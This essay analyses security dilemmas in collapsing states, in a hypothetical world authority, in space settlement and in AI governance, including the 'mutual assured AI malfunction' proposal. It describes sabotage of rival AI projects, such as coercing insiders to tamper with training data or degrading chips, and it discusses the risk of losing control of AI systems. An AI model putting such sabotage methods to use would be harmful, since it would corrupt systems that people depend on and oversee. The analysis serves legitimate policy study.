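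Suppose A and B from the arming game are now two blocs inside a world authority. Each can leave the enforcement service neutral or fill it with loyal officers. Neither wants to oppress the other, but each fears what the other would do if it took over the service first. If a bloc that lost control still had its courts, votes and some means of defense, each might need to be only 50 percent confident in the other, as when defense was easy in the original game. If the winner could crush the loser, each might need to be 89 percent confident, as when attack was easy.

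In many democracies, this internal dilemma is mild because a party that loses an election expects to keep its freedom and compete again. A world authority would need to give the same assurance to countries that have fought each other and have no shared history of handing over power. Before a government gives up its last weapons, it will want to know what it could still do if its rivals won control of the authority.

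Disarming the members completely would do the most to prevent war between them, but it would leave a losing bloc with no protection except the authority's own rules. Wendt's looser version, in which countries keep armies that the authority can call on, would make losing less frightening. But those countries could still fight each other, so some of the security dilemma would remain.

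## How to assess the danger while an authority is forming or failing

A world authority would have to be built before it could protect anyone, and it might later break up. Neither has happened on a world scale, but empires and federations have collapsed, and the groups inside them have had to protect themselves at short notice.

In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, the American political scientist Barry Posen (1993) used the term "emerging anarchy" for the situation of groups whose shared government has collapsed. He wanted to know why Serbs and Croats went to war when Yugoslavia fell apart, while Russians and Ukrainians had stayed at peace after the Soviet Union collapsed. He thought old hatreds explained too little about why some groups fought and others didn't.

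### Why collapse makes the dilemma worse

New groups usually have few tanks or aircraft, so their strength depends on how many people will fight and how well they hold together. A group that revives its flag and teaches its own history may only want to feel safer, but its neighbors see a more effective army. They can't learn much about its intentions from its weapons, since lightly armed infantry can defend a village or attack a neighboring one.

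The neighbors therefore look at how the group behaved the last time nobody restrained it. Posen points out that their evidence is poor, because the old regime suppressed or distorted the record, families passed on their own versions, and politicians now retell the worst parts to win support. As a result, each group tends to assume the worst about the others.

Geography can make attack look like the only defense. Suppose 20,000 members of one group live in a valley surrounded by another. They could not survive a siege, so their relatives across the border may think that only a quick offensive can save them. The surrounding group may see the valley as a base for invaders and want its people gone. A few men with machine guns can empty an undefended town, and neither side has enough of them to guard all its own towns, so each has a reason to attack the other's. The United Nations usually freezes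 the front line where it finds it, so the prospect of a ceasefire also encourages each side to take land early.

Weapons left behind by the old state open short windows of opportunity. If two groups have 1,000 rifles each and a depot between them holds 5,000, whichever group seizes it first will outgun the other six to one, so neither can safely leave it alone. The groups also build governments and armies at different speeds, and one that is ahead for now may want to settle disputes before the others catch up.

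### Posen's two cases

Posen's account of the two break-ups differs on nearly every point.

| | Serbs and Croats, 1990–1991 | Russians and Ukrainians, early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the other group | Mass killing during World War II | No major war between them, though the famine of the early 1930s could become a grievance |
| Isolated pockets | Serbs scattered across Croatia, whom only an offensive could reach | 12 million Russians in Ukraine, many of them near the Russian border |
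| Balance of power | Serbs ahead, but expecting to lose their lead | Russia about three times as strong, with no need to hurry |
| Nuclear weapons | None | On both sides' territory |
| Violent bands | Appeared early | None reported |

In the spring of 1990, Croatia's government reclassified its Serbs from a constituent nation to a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath. That August, Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on autonomy and guarded it with armed roadblocks. By October the Yugoslav army was impounding the heavy weapons stored for Croatia's territorial defense, and the Croats sped up their own preparations.

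Later events partly support the military reasoning. Serbs had feared in 1990 that their settlements would become impossible to defend, and in August 1995 a much stronger Croatian army retook most of the Serb-held territory within days. Well over 100,000 Serbs fled. But Serb forces had by then fought a war and driven out Croats, so the outcome does not show what would have happened to Serbs if they had accepted Croatian rule.

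Posen seems at first to have foreseen what happened in Ukraine. He warned that Russian nationalists might become "much more assertive" once the last nuclear weapon had left Ukraine, and he wanted the withdrawal to go slowly. Ukraine gave up its last warheads in 1996 in return for assurances about its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

The case for keeping the weapons was weaker than this suggests. Moscow controlled the launch systems, so the warheads deterred Russia mainly because Ukrainians might have seized them in a crisis, and trying to seize them could itself have started a war. Russia also did not attack until 18 years after the last warhead left. Posen expected fear of a rich and powerful Western coalition to restrain both countries, but it did not restrain Russia in 2022. He did say that Russians might think more about preventive action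 if Ukraine found strong allies while Russia was isolated. Stanojević's *Bezbednosna dilema u Ukrajini* revisits Posen's model after the fighting of 2014 to establish which circumstances had changed.

Fear does not explain the case of Crimea well. Posen himself doubted that Russian nationalists feared for the Russians there, who were a clear majority. The nationalists wanted the peninsula because they saw its conquest from the Turks as a national achievement. Violent bands, which Posen considered a warning sign, did appear in April 2014, when armed men led by a former Russian intelligence officer seized the eastern Ukrainian town of Sloviansk. But a government bent on expansion can evidently supply such bands itself.

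### When the fear is justified

James Fearon gave a different explanation in *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998). In a new state, the majority may sincerely promise to respect a minority's rights, but once it has built an army and police force, nothing can force it to keep that promise. The minority may therefore do better to rebel while the state is still weak, even if it fully understands the majority's present aims. The same commitment problem makes declining states fight early.

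Suppose a minority values full control of its region at 100 and puts its losses from fighting at 15. If it has a 40 percent chance of winning today, rebellion is worth 25. The majority offers a degree of self-rule worth 50. In two years the minority's chance of winning will be only 10 percent, too low to make a threat of rebellion believable, so the majority could then take everything back. Assuming that would leave the minority with nothing, it should accept the offer only if it thinks the majority is more than 50 percent likely to keep its word.

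Better information about motives may calm Posen's groups, but Fearon's minority needs someone who can enforce the bargain.

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) found that the same problem makes civil wars hard to end. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. States keep their own armies after a war, but the parties to a civil war have to merge theirs. During the merger, neither side can enforce the agreement or survive an attack. Walter argues that even a plan that is 95 percent safe may look unacceptable to people who would be killed if it failed.

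Her own data cover 41 civil wars, eight of which ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. An outside power guaranteed the parties' safety in six of the wars, and all six reached such a settlement. Two of the other 35 did. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a guarantee, because the parties in 24 of those 35 wars never held serious talks. Among the 17 wars with talks, all six with a guarantee reached a lasting settlement, compared with two of the 11 without one.

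The difference is still large, but there are few cases, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look promising. Some of the successes are also debatable. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a settlement, though most historians date the end of that civil war to 1990, and Sudan's 1972 peace collapsed in 1983. Her two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, support her reasoning better than the totals do, because the rivals there had no organized armies to disband and so neither side had to go through a period of being defenseless.

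The talks that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe in 1979 show that the parties cared more about military security than about seats in parliament. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe had said that he would let his opponent have every seat as long as his own side had the army. He signed after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of whom stayed with his fighters at their assembly points.

### Leaders who used fear

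Many scholars think Posen made the Yugoslav war look too much like an accident. Paul Roe (2000), in *Former Yugoslavia*, argues that a security dilemma in Butterfield's sense exists only when misperception directly causes the conflict. He finds the label "for the most part untenable" in Yugoslavia's case. Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, regards both the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic and the Croatian leader Franjo Tudjman as aggressors, and adds that Tudjman would be an aggressor even if Milosevic had turned him into one.

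In *Ethnic Violence and the Societal Security Dilemma* (2004), Roe criticizes scholars for lumping very different conflicts together and sorts them into three kinds. In a tight dilemma, both groups could be safe but don't realize it. In a regular dilemma, both want only safety, but what would make one safe would actually endanger the other. A loose dilemma involves a party with hostile aims. If Croatia's Serbs had needed only their own schools and a secure legal status, clear promises might have been enough. If they could feel safe only by taking territory out of Croatia, promises would not have helped. If Milosevic simply wanted a larger Serbia, promises would have encouraged him.

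Roe's *Misperception and ethnic conflict* (2002) uses the Romanian city of Tirgu Mures as an example of misperception. Early in 1990, after the dictator Nicolae Ceausescu fell, Hungarians there sought the return of teaching in their own language. Romanian pupils had to leave some of their schools, and many Romanians came to believe that Hungarian demands threatened their own identity. Three days of fighting in March killed about six people. Roe blames the weak Romanian state, which gave the two groups no reliable way to make their intentions clear. Such violence can happen even when nobody is seeking independence, and an assessment that shared Posen's focus on territory and armies would miss the danger.

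Stuart Kaufman combines the two explanations. According to *Towards a new societal security dilemma* (Bilgic, 2013), he thinks Milosevic's deliberate policies came first and caused the anarchy, after which the groups' fear of each other could no longer be stopped. This seems the most convincing account of Yugoslavia. Posen's mechanisms better explain why ordinary people followed such leaders than why the leaders acted.

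Many countries have broken up peacefully. Czechs and Slovaks separated in 1993 without fighting. They divided most federal property, including military equipment, at about two to one, in line with their populations, and neither side had to rush to seize weapons. Estonia and Latvia left the Soviet Union with large Russian minorities and denied many of them automatic citizenship, yet no war followed. Posen could reply that Russia was strong enough to protect those minorities later and so had no reason to hurry. But anyone who studies only the breakups that led to war will overestimate the danger. Ethnic diversity is also a poor warning sign, since Fearon and Laitin found that it does not by itself make a country more prone to civil war.

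### Before members disarm

Posen described groups that suddenly have to provide their own protection. If an authority were forming, the reverse would happen, and separate armed groups would give up their own protection. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist who explained much of world politics by anarchy, thought this would be dangerous too. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". States have more reason to fight for control of a central authority when it has more power.

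Waltz's argument was theoretical, and he had no case to cite. Posen and Walter studied groups within countries, so applying their findings to a world authority is an analogy. States already have governments, trained armies and intelligence services, which should make them less prone to panic than a newly formed militia, but their weapons are far more destructive.

Walter's contrast between civil and interstate wars suggests a specific danger for an authority that would hold all the major weapons. An ordinary arms treaty leaves each state with an army to fall back on. This authority would require states to disarm, which the parties to civil wars rarely manage to do. No outside power could guarantee the states' safety, and any member strong enough to do so would also be one of the parties that the others feared.

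Hidden weapons also matter more as disarmament proceeds. Ten secret warheads make little difference when every rival has 300, but they could give their owner a monopoly once the others have none. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 5 percent chance of hiding a few warheads, the chance that at least one did would be 37 percent. A government that recognized this risk would have a reason to hide some of its own.

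### While enforcement is being concentrated

Suppose ten equal members have 100 military units each, and each hands over ten units a year to the authority. After one year the authority has 100 units and each member has 90, so it is already stronger than any single member. A bloc of five could still resist it after three years, with 350 units against 300, but not after four, with 300 against 400.

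A bloc that expects to lose votes in the authority is in much the same position as Fearon's minority. For about three years, it could leave or fight with a good chance of success. Halving the pace would give it nearly seven years to judge how the authority behaves, but it would still eventually become unable to defend itself. Walter makes the same point about gradual disarmament in civil wars.

Members would therefore watch who commands and staffs the force at least as closely as they watch its size. A bloc's votes in an assembly would do little to make up for its rivals supplying most of the officers, as Mugabe saw. Sudan's 1972 agreement is a partial model. It had only a weak outside guarantee, but it divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. An authority could divide its own commands among rival blocs in the same way.

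### If the authority splits

A split would bring back emerging anarchy, possibly worse than before the authority existed. Members that had disarmed would need to rebuild their forces quickly, and the largest stock of weapons would belong to an organization that no longer had an agreed commander. Its bases could resemble Posen's isolated pockets. A host country might seize a base before its rivals could, and the countries whose citizens served there might try to rescue them.

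The two break-ups that Posen studied suggest that nobody inherits such a force in an orderly way. The Yugoslav army belonged to the whole federation but ended up fighting largely on the Serbian side. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine had warheads on its soil that Moscow controlled. Similarly, one faction might hold the authority's weapons while another held the codes, and each would have reason to act before the other got what it lacked.

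Monitoring records are easier to divide than weapons because everyone can take a copy, but whoever kept the sensors running would soon have the only up-to-date list of targets. An enforcement AI can be copied too, so it would probably be most useful to the faction with the most computing power. It might also follow orders that people would refuse or evade. Many Serbian reservists, for example, avoided service in 1991.

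Members could agree on the terms of a break-up in advance. They could fix each member's share of the equipment, following the Czech and Slovak example, or design the enforcement systems to shut down unless several blocs keep renewing their consent. A shutdown would stop any faction from seizing the systems, but it would also end the world's protection against engineered diseases or dangerous AI when governments were least able to cooperate.

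The longer an authority would last, the more danger is worth accepting to create it. In the earlier example, an authority cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. Leaving aside the risk of tyranny, states could accept up to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe during its formation and still be safer overall if it lasted a century. If it lasted only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 8 percent, and lower once states allowed for the danger of the split itself.

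## How to apply the theory to settlements in space

Even a world authority that held together might be unable to protect or police people who moved far enough away. Advanced AI could help people spread to other planets, and eventually to other stars, by designing ships and building habitats before anyone arrived. If no government could reach all the settlements, they would exist under anarchy, and the security dilemma could return.

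### The case against expansion

Daniel Deudney, who argues that people need a common government once they can quickly reach each other with weapons, applied this idea to space in *Dark Skies* (2020). Space near Earth is already dangerous because nuclear missiles fly through it and armed forces depend on satellites. *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a Pentagon official's view that Chinese and American attacks on each other's satellites are the most likely trigger for nuclear war.

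Settlements would create new dangers. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney's warning that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system about as fast as missiles cross the Earth. By his rule, Earth and Mars would then need a common government. Colonists might also steer asteroids toward a planet. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists these "planetoid bombs" among his six kinds of threat. Deudney would put off colonization, perhaps for centuries. A 2023 review with the same title as his book, *Dark Skies*, objects that he gives little support for his prediction that his own policies would turn out better.

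Phil Torres, who later proposed a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence, made a broader argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarized it for Nautilus. Torres argued that settlers would evolve apart, and would change their bodies and minds with technology much faster than evolution could. Their languages and beliefs would also drift, until one population might doubt that another was conscious. They would arm because they could not trust each other. A cosmic government could not stop them, because its police would arrive decades late. A ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach Gliese 581, one of Torres's examples, which is about 20 light-years away.

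Torres thinks deterrence would fail as well. With billions of populations, a victim might not know whom to punish. Defenses have also tended to lag behind weapons, and a population that is vulnerable only briefly can still be wiped out. Even a peaceful population might start a preventive war against another that could threaten it someday.

### Whether distance removes the quarrel

The philosopher John Danaher replies in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that this argument shows only that nobody can rule out a terrible war, though Torres sometimes seems to claim that one is likely. The weaker claim is enough for Torres, who judges policies by their worst outcomes and therefore wants to delay settlement as long as possible. Danaher thinks that by this standard many ordinary activities would also require extreme caution.

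He also expects isolated settlements to fight less, because people 200 light-years apart do not compete for the same resources. This argument works well for conflicts driven by greed but less well for those driven by fear, since in Herz's account groups can fear each other without any quarrel over resources.

Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that populations that leave biology behind will also leave behind the aggression that evolution gave them. Even if they do, they could still arm out of caution. His better argument is that Torres does not distinguish between expansion within the solar system, to nearby stars, and to other galaxies. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to travel between nearby stars, and they can take millions of years or more to travel between galaxies.

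Cirkovic also calculates that pulling apart all the stars in the Milky Way would require converting more than 3,000 suns completely into energy, so he dismisses the idea of weapons that destroy galaxies. But an attacker would need far less energy to destroy a settlement.

### How much damage a fast object can do

An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is about 1.00504, so one kilogram carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. That equals about 108 kilotons of TNT, or roughly seven Hiroshima bombs.

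The attacker has to supply all of that energy, but a one-gigawatt power station produces as much in a little over five days. Building the launcher is harder, since a tenth of the speed of light is more than 150 times as fast as any spacecraft has flown. A habitat in open space is more exposed than Earth, whose atmosphere would stop a one-kilogram object high above the ground.

Whether such weapons favor attack depends largely on distance. The table shows how much warning a defender would get if it saw the launch of an object moving at a tenth of the speed of light. Lasers give no warning, but an attacker has to aim them using old information. The last column shows how far a habitat would stray from its expected position before the beam arrived if the habitat changed its speed by one meter per second just after the light the attacker sees had left it. The figures ignore gravity.

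| Distance | One-way signal | Warning of the object | Error in the laser's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.4 km |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 3.3 hours | 2.7 km |
| Nearest star | 4.25 years | 38 years | 270,000 km |
| 100 light-years | 100 years | 900 years | 6.3 million km |

Beams also spread as they travel. The narrowest spot a mirror can produce is about 2.44 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the mirror's width. With infrared light of one micrometer, a mirror 100 meters wide could focus a beam on a 10-kilometer habitat near Mars, even when Mars is at its farthest. Hitting a habitat of the same size at the nearest star would require a mirror nearly 10,000 kilometers wide, and the habitat would probably have moved before the beam arrived.

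An object with its own sensors can correct its aim as it approaches, so it is a better weapon against moving targets than an object without them. But the defender only has to push it off course. If the object is a year away from Earth and aimed at the center, a sideways push of 0.2 meters per second is enough to make it miss. The object can steer back until it runs out of fuel, after which the defender can make it miss. The main uncertainty is detection. A small, cold, dark object may go unnoticed for most of its journey, so a defender that missed the launch might get very little warning.

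In a June 2026 talk for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin discussed the extreme case of a war between two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy. Drawing on an AI researcher's analysis, he concludes that defenders have a strong advantage if they live in billions of habitats whose orbits shift unpredictably. Invaders would have to slow down on arrival, which would make them easy to see for thousands of years. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) likewise finds that most weapons fail at such distances because they cannot deliver enough energy to the target.

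Wiblin's conclusion does not cover planets, whose orbits an attacker can predict millions of years ahead. It also assumes that neither side has any useful technology left to invent, which is far from true of a new colony.

Close to Earth, attackers seem to have the advantage. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict in space favors the side that takes the initiative and that defenders must counterattack at once, though he does not think this makes war inevitable. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, also thinks new technology helps attackers there, and recommends defensive doctrine and more information sharing. Both write about satellites, which move on predictable orbits within easy reach of their enemies. Habitats near Mars would have only a little more room to dodge.

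### Young settlements and retaliation

A new settlement with one habitat would be easy to destroy. An older neighbor that expected it to become dangerous might be tempted to attack before it could disperse, as is usual when power is shifting. Between stars, though, the settlers could often disperse before a weapon arrived. News of a settlement at the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and an object launched that day at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42. Settlers who dispersed within 46 years would be safe from it, but they could still face faster weapons and enemies around their own star.

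Power could shift faster inside the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a weak country on Earth could overtake the leader by building solar collectors in space. Its rivals would be close enough to stop it, so they might try.

Dispersal protects a settlement's ability to retaliate as well as its people. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a study of deterrence between civilizations, points out that self-contained habitats in the outer parts of a star system might escape a first attack. It concludes that a perfect first strike will always be much harder to prepare than a force that can retaliate. But retaliation would be slow. If both sides used objects moving at a tenth of the speed of light, a settlement at the nearest star would be hit about 85 years after it attacked, and the leaders who ordered the attack might be dead by then.

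Having many settlements is not always safer. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about disasters that could spread across a galaxy, such as hostile self-replicating machines. As in the earlier example of 1,000 actors, a tiny risk from each settlement could add up to a large one. This is more a reason to do research than a forecast, because nobody knows whether such a disaster is possible.

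### Engines that are also weapons

Vaynman and Volpe's distinction between military and civilian uses almost disappears at the speeds needed to travel between stars. A 1,000-tonne ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 108,000 megatons of energy, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons. The lasers that could push ships between stars could also burn targets. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, proposed using about 100 gigawatts of laser power to send one-gram probes past a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light. Even one of these probes would hit with the energy of about 440 tons of TNT.

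Protecting a planet from asteroids raises the same problem. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid, shortening its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one toward it. An asteroid would usually make a poor surprise weapon, since it would take years to arrive and other countries could track it. But if only one government could deflect asteroids, it could refuse to do so when one threatened a rival.

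Braking is the best available sign of peaceful intent. A ship that slows at a hundredth of Earth's gravity has to start almost ten years before it arrives, and the settlement can see whether it does. A ship that keeps its speed is either passing through or attacking. Watching for braking would not catch a ship that released a few small objects at full speed before it began to slow.

### Bargaining with a delay

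Not counting time to think, ten offers and ten replies would take at most about seven and a half hours between Earth and Mars, but 85 years between Earth and the nearest star.

Messages from a distant settlement are also years old when they arrive. If a friendly settlement has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it has done so by the time its message arrives is about 4 percent for a settlement at the nearest star and 63 percent for one 100 light-years away. *MAD with Aliens?* adds that a civilization can do little to verify another's statements without a physical visit. Inspectors could live in the settlement permanently, but their reports would be just as old, and the settlement might control what they sent.

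Delay also weakens the threat of lost cooperation. Suppose a settlement gains one unit a year by breaking an agreement until the other side's response reaches it, then loses one unit a year forever. These payoffs are invented, but if the settlement values each year at 95 percent of the one before, it benefits from cheating when the response takes longer than about 13.5 years. Earth could cut off a settlement at the nearest star from new inventions within 8.5 years of a violation, so that threat might work. The threat of force would fail because news of the violation would have to reach Earth before it sent ships, and at a tenth of the speed of light they would arrive about 47 years after the violation.

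Cirkovic argues that delays of years or decades are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. The model partly supports him. A settlement that valued each year at 99 percent of the one before would be deterred by any response that came within 69 years. But an empire's army traveled nearly as fast as its letters, while a ship at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten times as long as a message.

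### Rules that leave with the settlers

If nobody can enforce rules later, people could agree on them before the ships depart. *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford's reply to Deudney, opens with Kant's call for an international state and Alexander Hamilton's advice to design constitutions for "remote futurity". Kovic (2021) also wants governance in place before colonization but doubts that it will come in time, because there has been so little progress in recent decades.

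The main existing agreement is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. According to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), the treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from Earth orbit, but not necessarily other weapons. On the Moon and other planets, it forbids weapons tests, military maneuvers and permanent military outposts. Few precedents show whether a settlement could keep weapons to defend itself, and a laser built for propulsion might not count as a weapon.

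Rules better suited to the distances involved could require every ship to publish its course and start braking at an agreed point, and every settlement to disperse before it builds a large launcher. Settlers would have their own reasons to disperse, which makes the second rule more likely to last. Stricter rules would need enforcement, perhaps by AI systems that travel with the settlers and refuse to help attack another star, much as Delaney suggested for American AI. But if such a rule contained a mistake, people on Earth could not correct it for years.

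### The solar system and the stars

| Question | Within the solar system | Between stars | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a reply take? | Minutes or hours | At least 8.5 years | Physics |
| Can an attacker hit a moving habitat? | Probably | Only with great difficulty | Physics, and guesses about sensors |
| Can outsiders inspect? | Yes, if the host agrees | Only through old reports | Physics for the delay, politics for access |
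| Will the settlers become strangers? | Slowly, if at all | Quite possibly | Guesses about biology and politics |
| Could a common government last? | Perhaps | Probably not by force | Mostly guesses about politics |

Deudney's worry is therefore most convincing inside the solar system, where weapons could arrive quickly. But governments also have the best tools for reducing the danger there. They could inspect launchers, share control of asteroid defenses and send help within months or years. A Mars settlement would probably depend on Earth for chips and medicines for a long time, which would discourage it from attacking. But trade can also cause disputes, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* notes that countries with no dealings, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, do not go to war with each other.

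Torres is probably right that no government could police the stars as a state polices its citizens. The claim that fear would be permanent is much weaker, because it depends on how settlers change and on whether they can hide or disperse. Settlers who can hide or disperse may be able to ignore neighbors they do not trust.

Delay is also risky, since a disaster on Earth could kill everyone before anyone had left. According to Cirkovic, the traditional estimate of the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, waiting 300 years would add a risk of about three in a million. Human-made dangers, such as engineered diseases, are a stronger reason to hurry, but a settlement protects against them only once it can survive without supplies from Earth.

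## How four designs for securing civilization compare

Settlements that could survive without Earth are a long way off, so any effort to protect humanity soon has to happen on Earth, where the great powers can already threaten one another. A coalition could maintain a decisive lead in AI and use it to keep order. Rival powers could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. A common body could monitor everyone and enforce rules. Countries could also share defenses without putting anyone in charge. Real policies mix these designs, but each design creates different fears.

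### A coalition with a lasting lead

A coalition far ahead of everyone else would not need to hurry, so it could test each new system for as long as it liked. It could intervene without waiting for a vote if someone were preparing an engineered pandemic. It could also start without an agreement from its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei makes a milder case for a lead. He calls for slower AI development and asks companies to accept outside evaluators, but he also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, because a lead gives them time to make AI safe. If the leader is seven months ahead and pauses development to work on safety, a rival moving at the leader's old pace catches up in seven months. If chip restrictions halve the rival's pace, catching up takes 14 months.

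A coalition that uses up its lead on safety cannot also keep it to police the world, because the two sides are level after the 14 months. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about the coalition's aims by watching whether its lead shrinks.

Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint of "fearmongering" easier to understand. It proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. American policy has not reassured China either. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an American lead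 the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right about the attacks, but a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify a larger Chinese program.

The main weakness of this design is that the coalition has to race for its lead before it can relax. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments that fear defeat to accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of their AI. Ten percent is about 33,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

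Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that rivals would let a national project finish. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips and easy to see from space, where many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals.

### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on the rivals' ability to stop such a project. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

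The argument starts with a state that watches a rival race toward superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The watching state loses either way, so it will try to stop the project.

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project in many ways. Its spies can read the developers' messages to find out what to attack. It can then blackmail an insider into tampering with the training data, or make chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, it can openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

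The racing state would struggle to protect itself. Burying a data center can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction. Each state can foresee this, so neither tries for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would show which data centers run only ordinary services, so that rivals leave them alone. The standoff would last only while states worked out how to develop AI more safely.

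This design has the great advantage of needing no treaty and very little trust. It might restrain a greedy state as well as a frightened one.

RAND researchers Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised several objections, which Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat to attack them is hard to believe. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and no obvious threshold separates acceptable research from a bid for dominance. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. Each side would also study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

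Even careful governments would make mistakes under these conditions. Suppose each reviews the other's program every month and has a 1 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that the program is a bid for dominance. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one government makes this mistake within ten years is about 91 percent.

Delaney collects some replies. Computing power is still concentrated in a few places, so sabotage doesn't have to begin with missiles. China might only need to claim that it had hidden malicious code in American models, since the United States might then hesitate to use them militarily. Unclear thresholds can also deter. NATO countries have no precise rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but the possibility probably makes Russia more cautious. Small attacks could also show where a government draws the line and leave time to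 negotiate.

These replies make limited sabotage look fairly credible, but they don't solve the problem of poor intelligence, because a government can still order a small attack by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which helps an attacker hide. This unpredictability also means that a company may blame a foreign government for an ordinary failure, and that a government may never notice a real attack and so not be deterred by it.

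Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side gaining from a first strike, whereas states enforce MAIM by striking first. MAIM also requires AI companies to stay fairly easy to break into. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise them against the highest level of cybersecurity. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and a weakness that lets in Chinese intelligence may let in criminals too.

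### A common body

A common body could replace these private judgments with shared ones. All members would see the same inspection reports and could agree in advance on what counts as a violation. If the body had to shut down a dangerous project, the shutdown would look less like one rival attacking another.

The United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would have owned or controlled the most dangerous parts of the industry worldwide, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. Each country's preferred order would have left the other exposed for a time, and the plan failed.

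Inspectors now have better tools. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI chips could confirm their own location by measuring how long signals take to travel. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the round trip to a server in Singapore would take nearly 40 milliseconds longer. This shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. To check the computation, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that examines code on site and reports only whether the owner has complied. The host would have to be sure that the inspector would not reveal the host's secrets, and everyone else would have to be sure that the host had not altered the inspector.

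The United States and China have begun with something much smaller, a government dialogue on AI. They agreed to start it in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held the first session during trade talks in September. Later that month President Xi visited the United States, and the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

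Bessent expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Reports from late November describe the leaders' meeting but no separate round of the dialogue.

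The incident channel is also unfinished. Two days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

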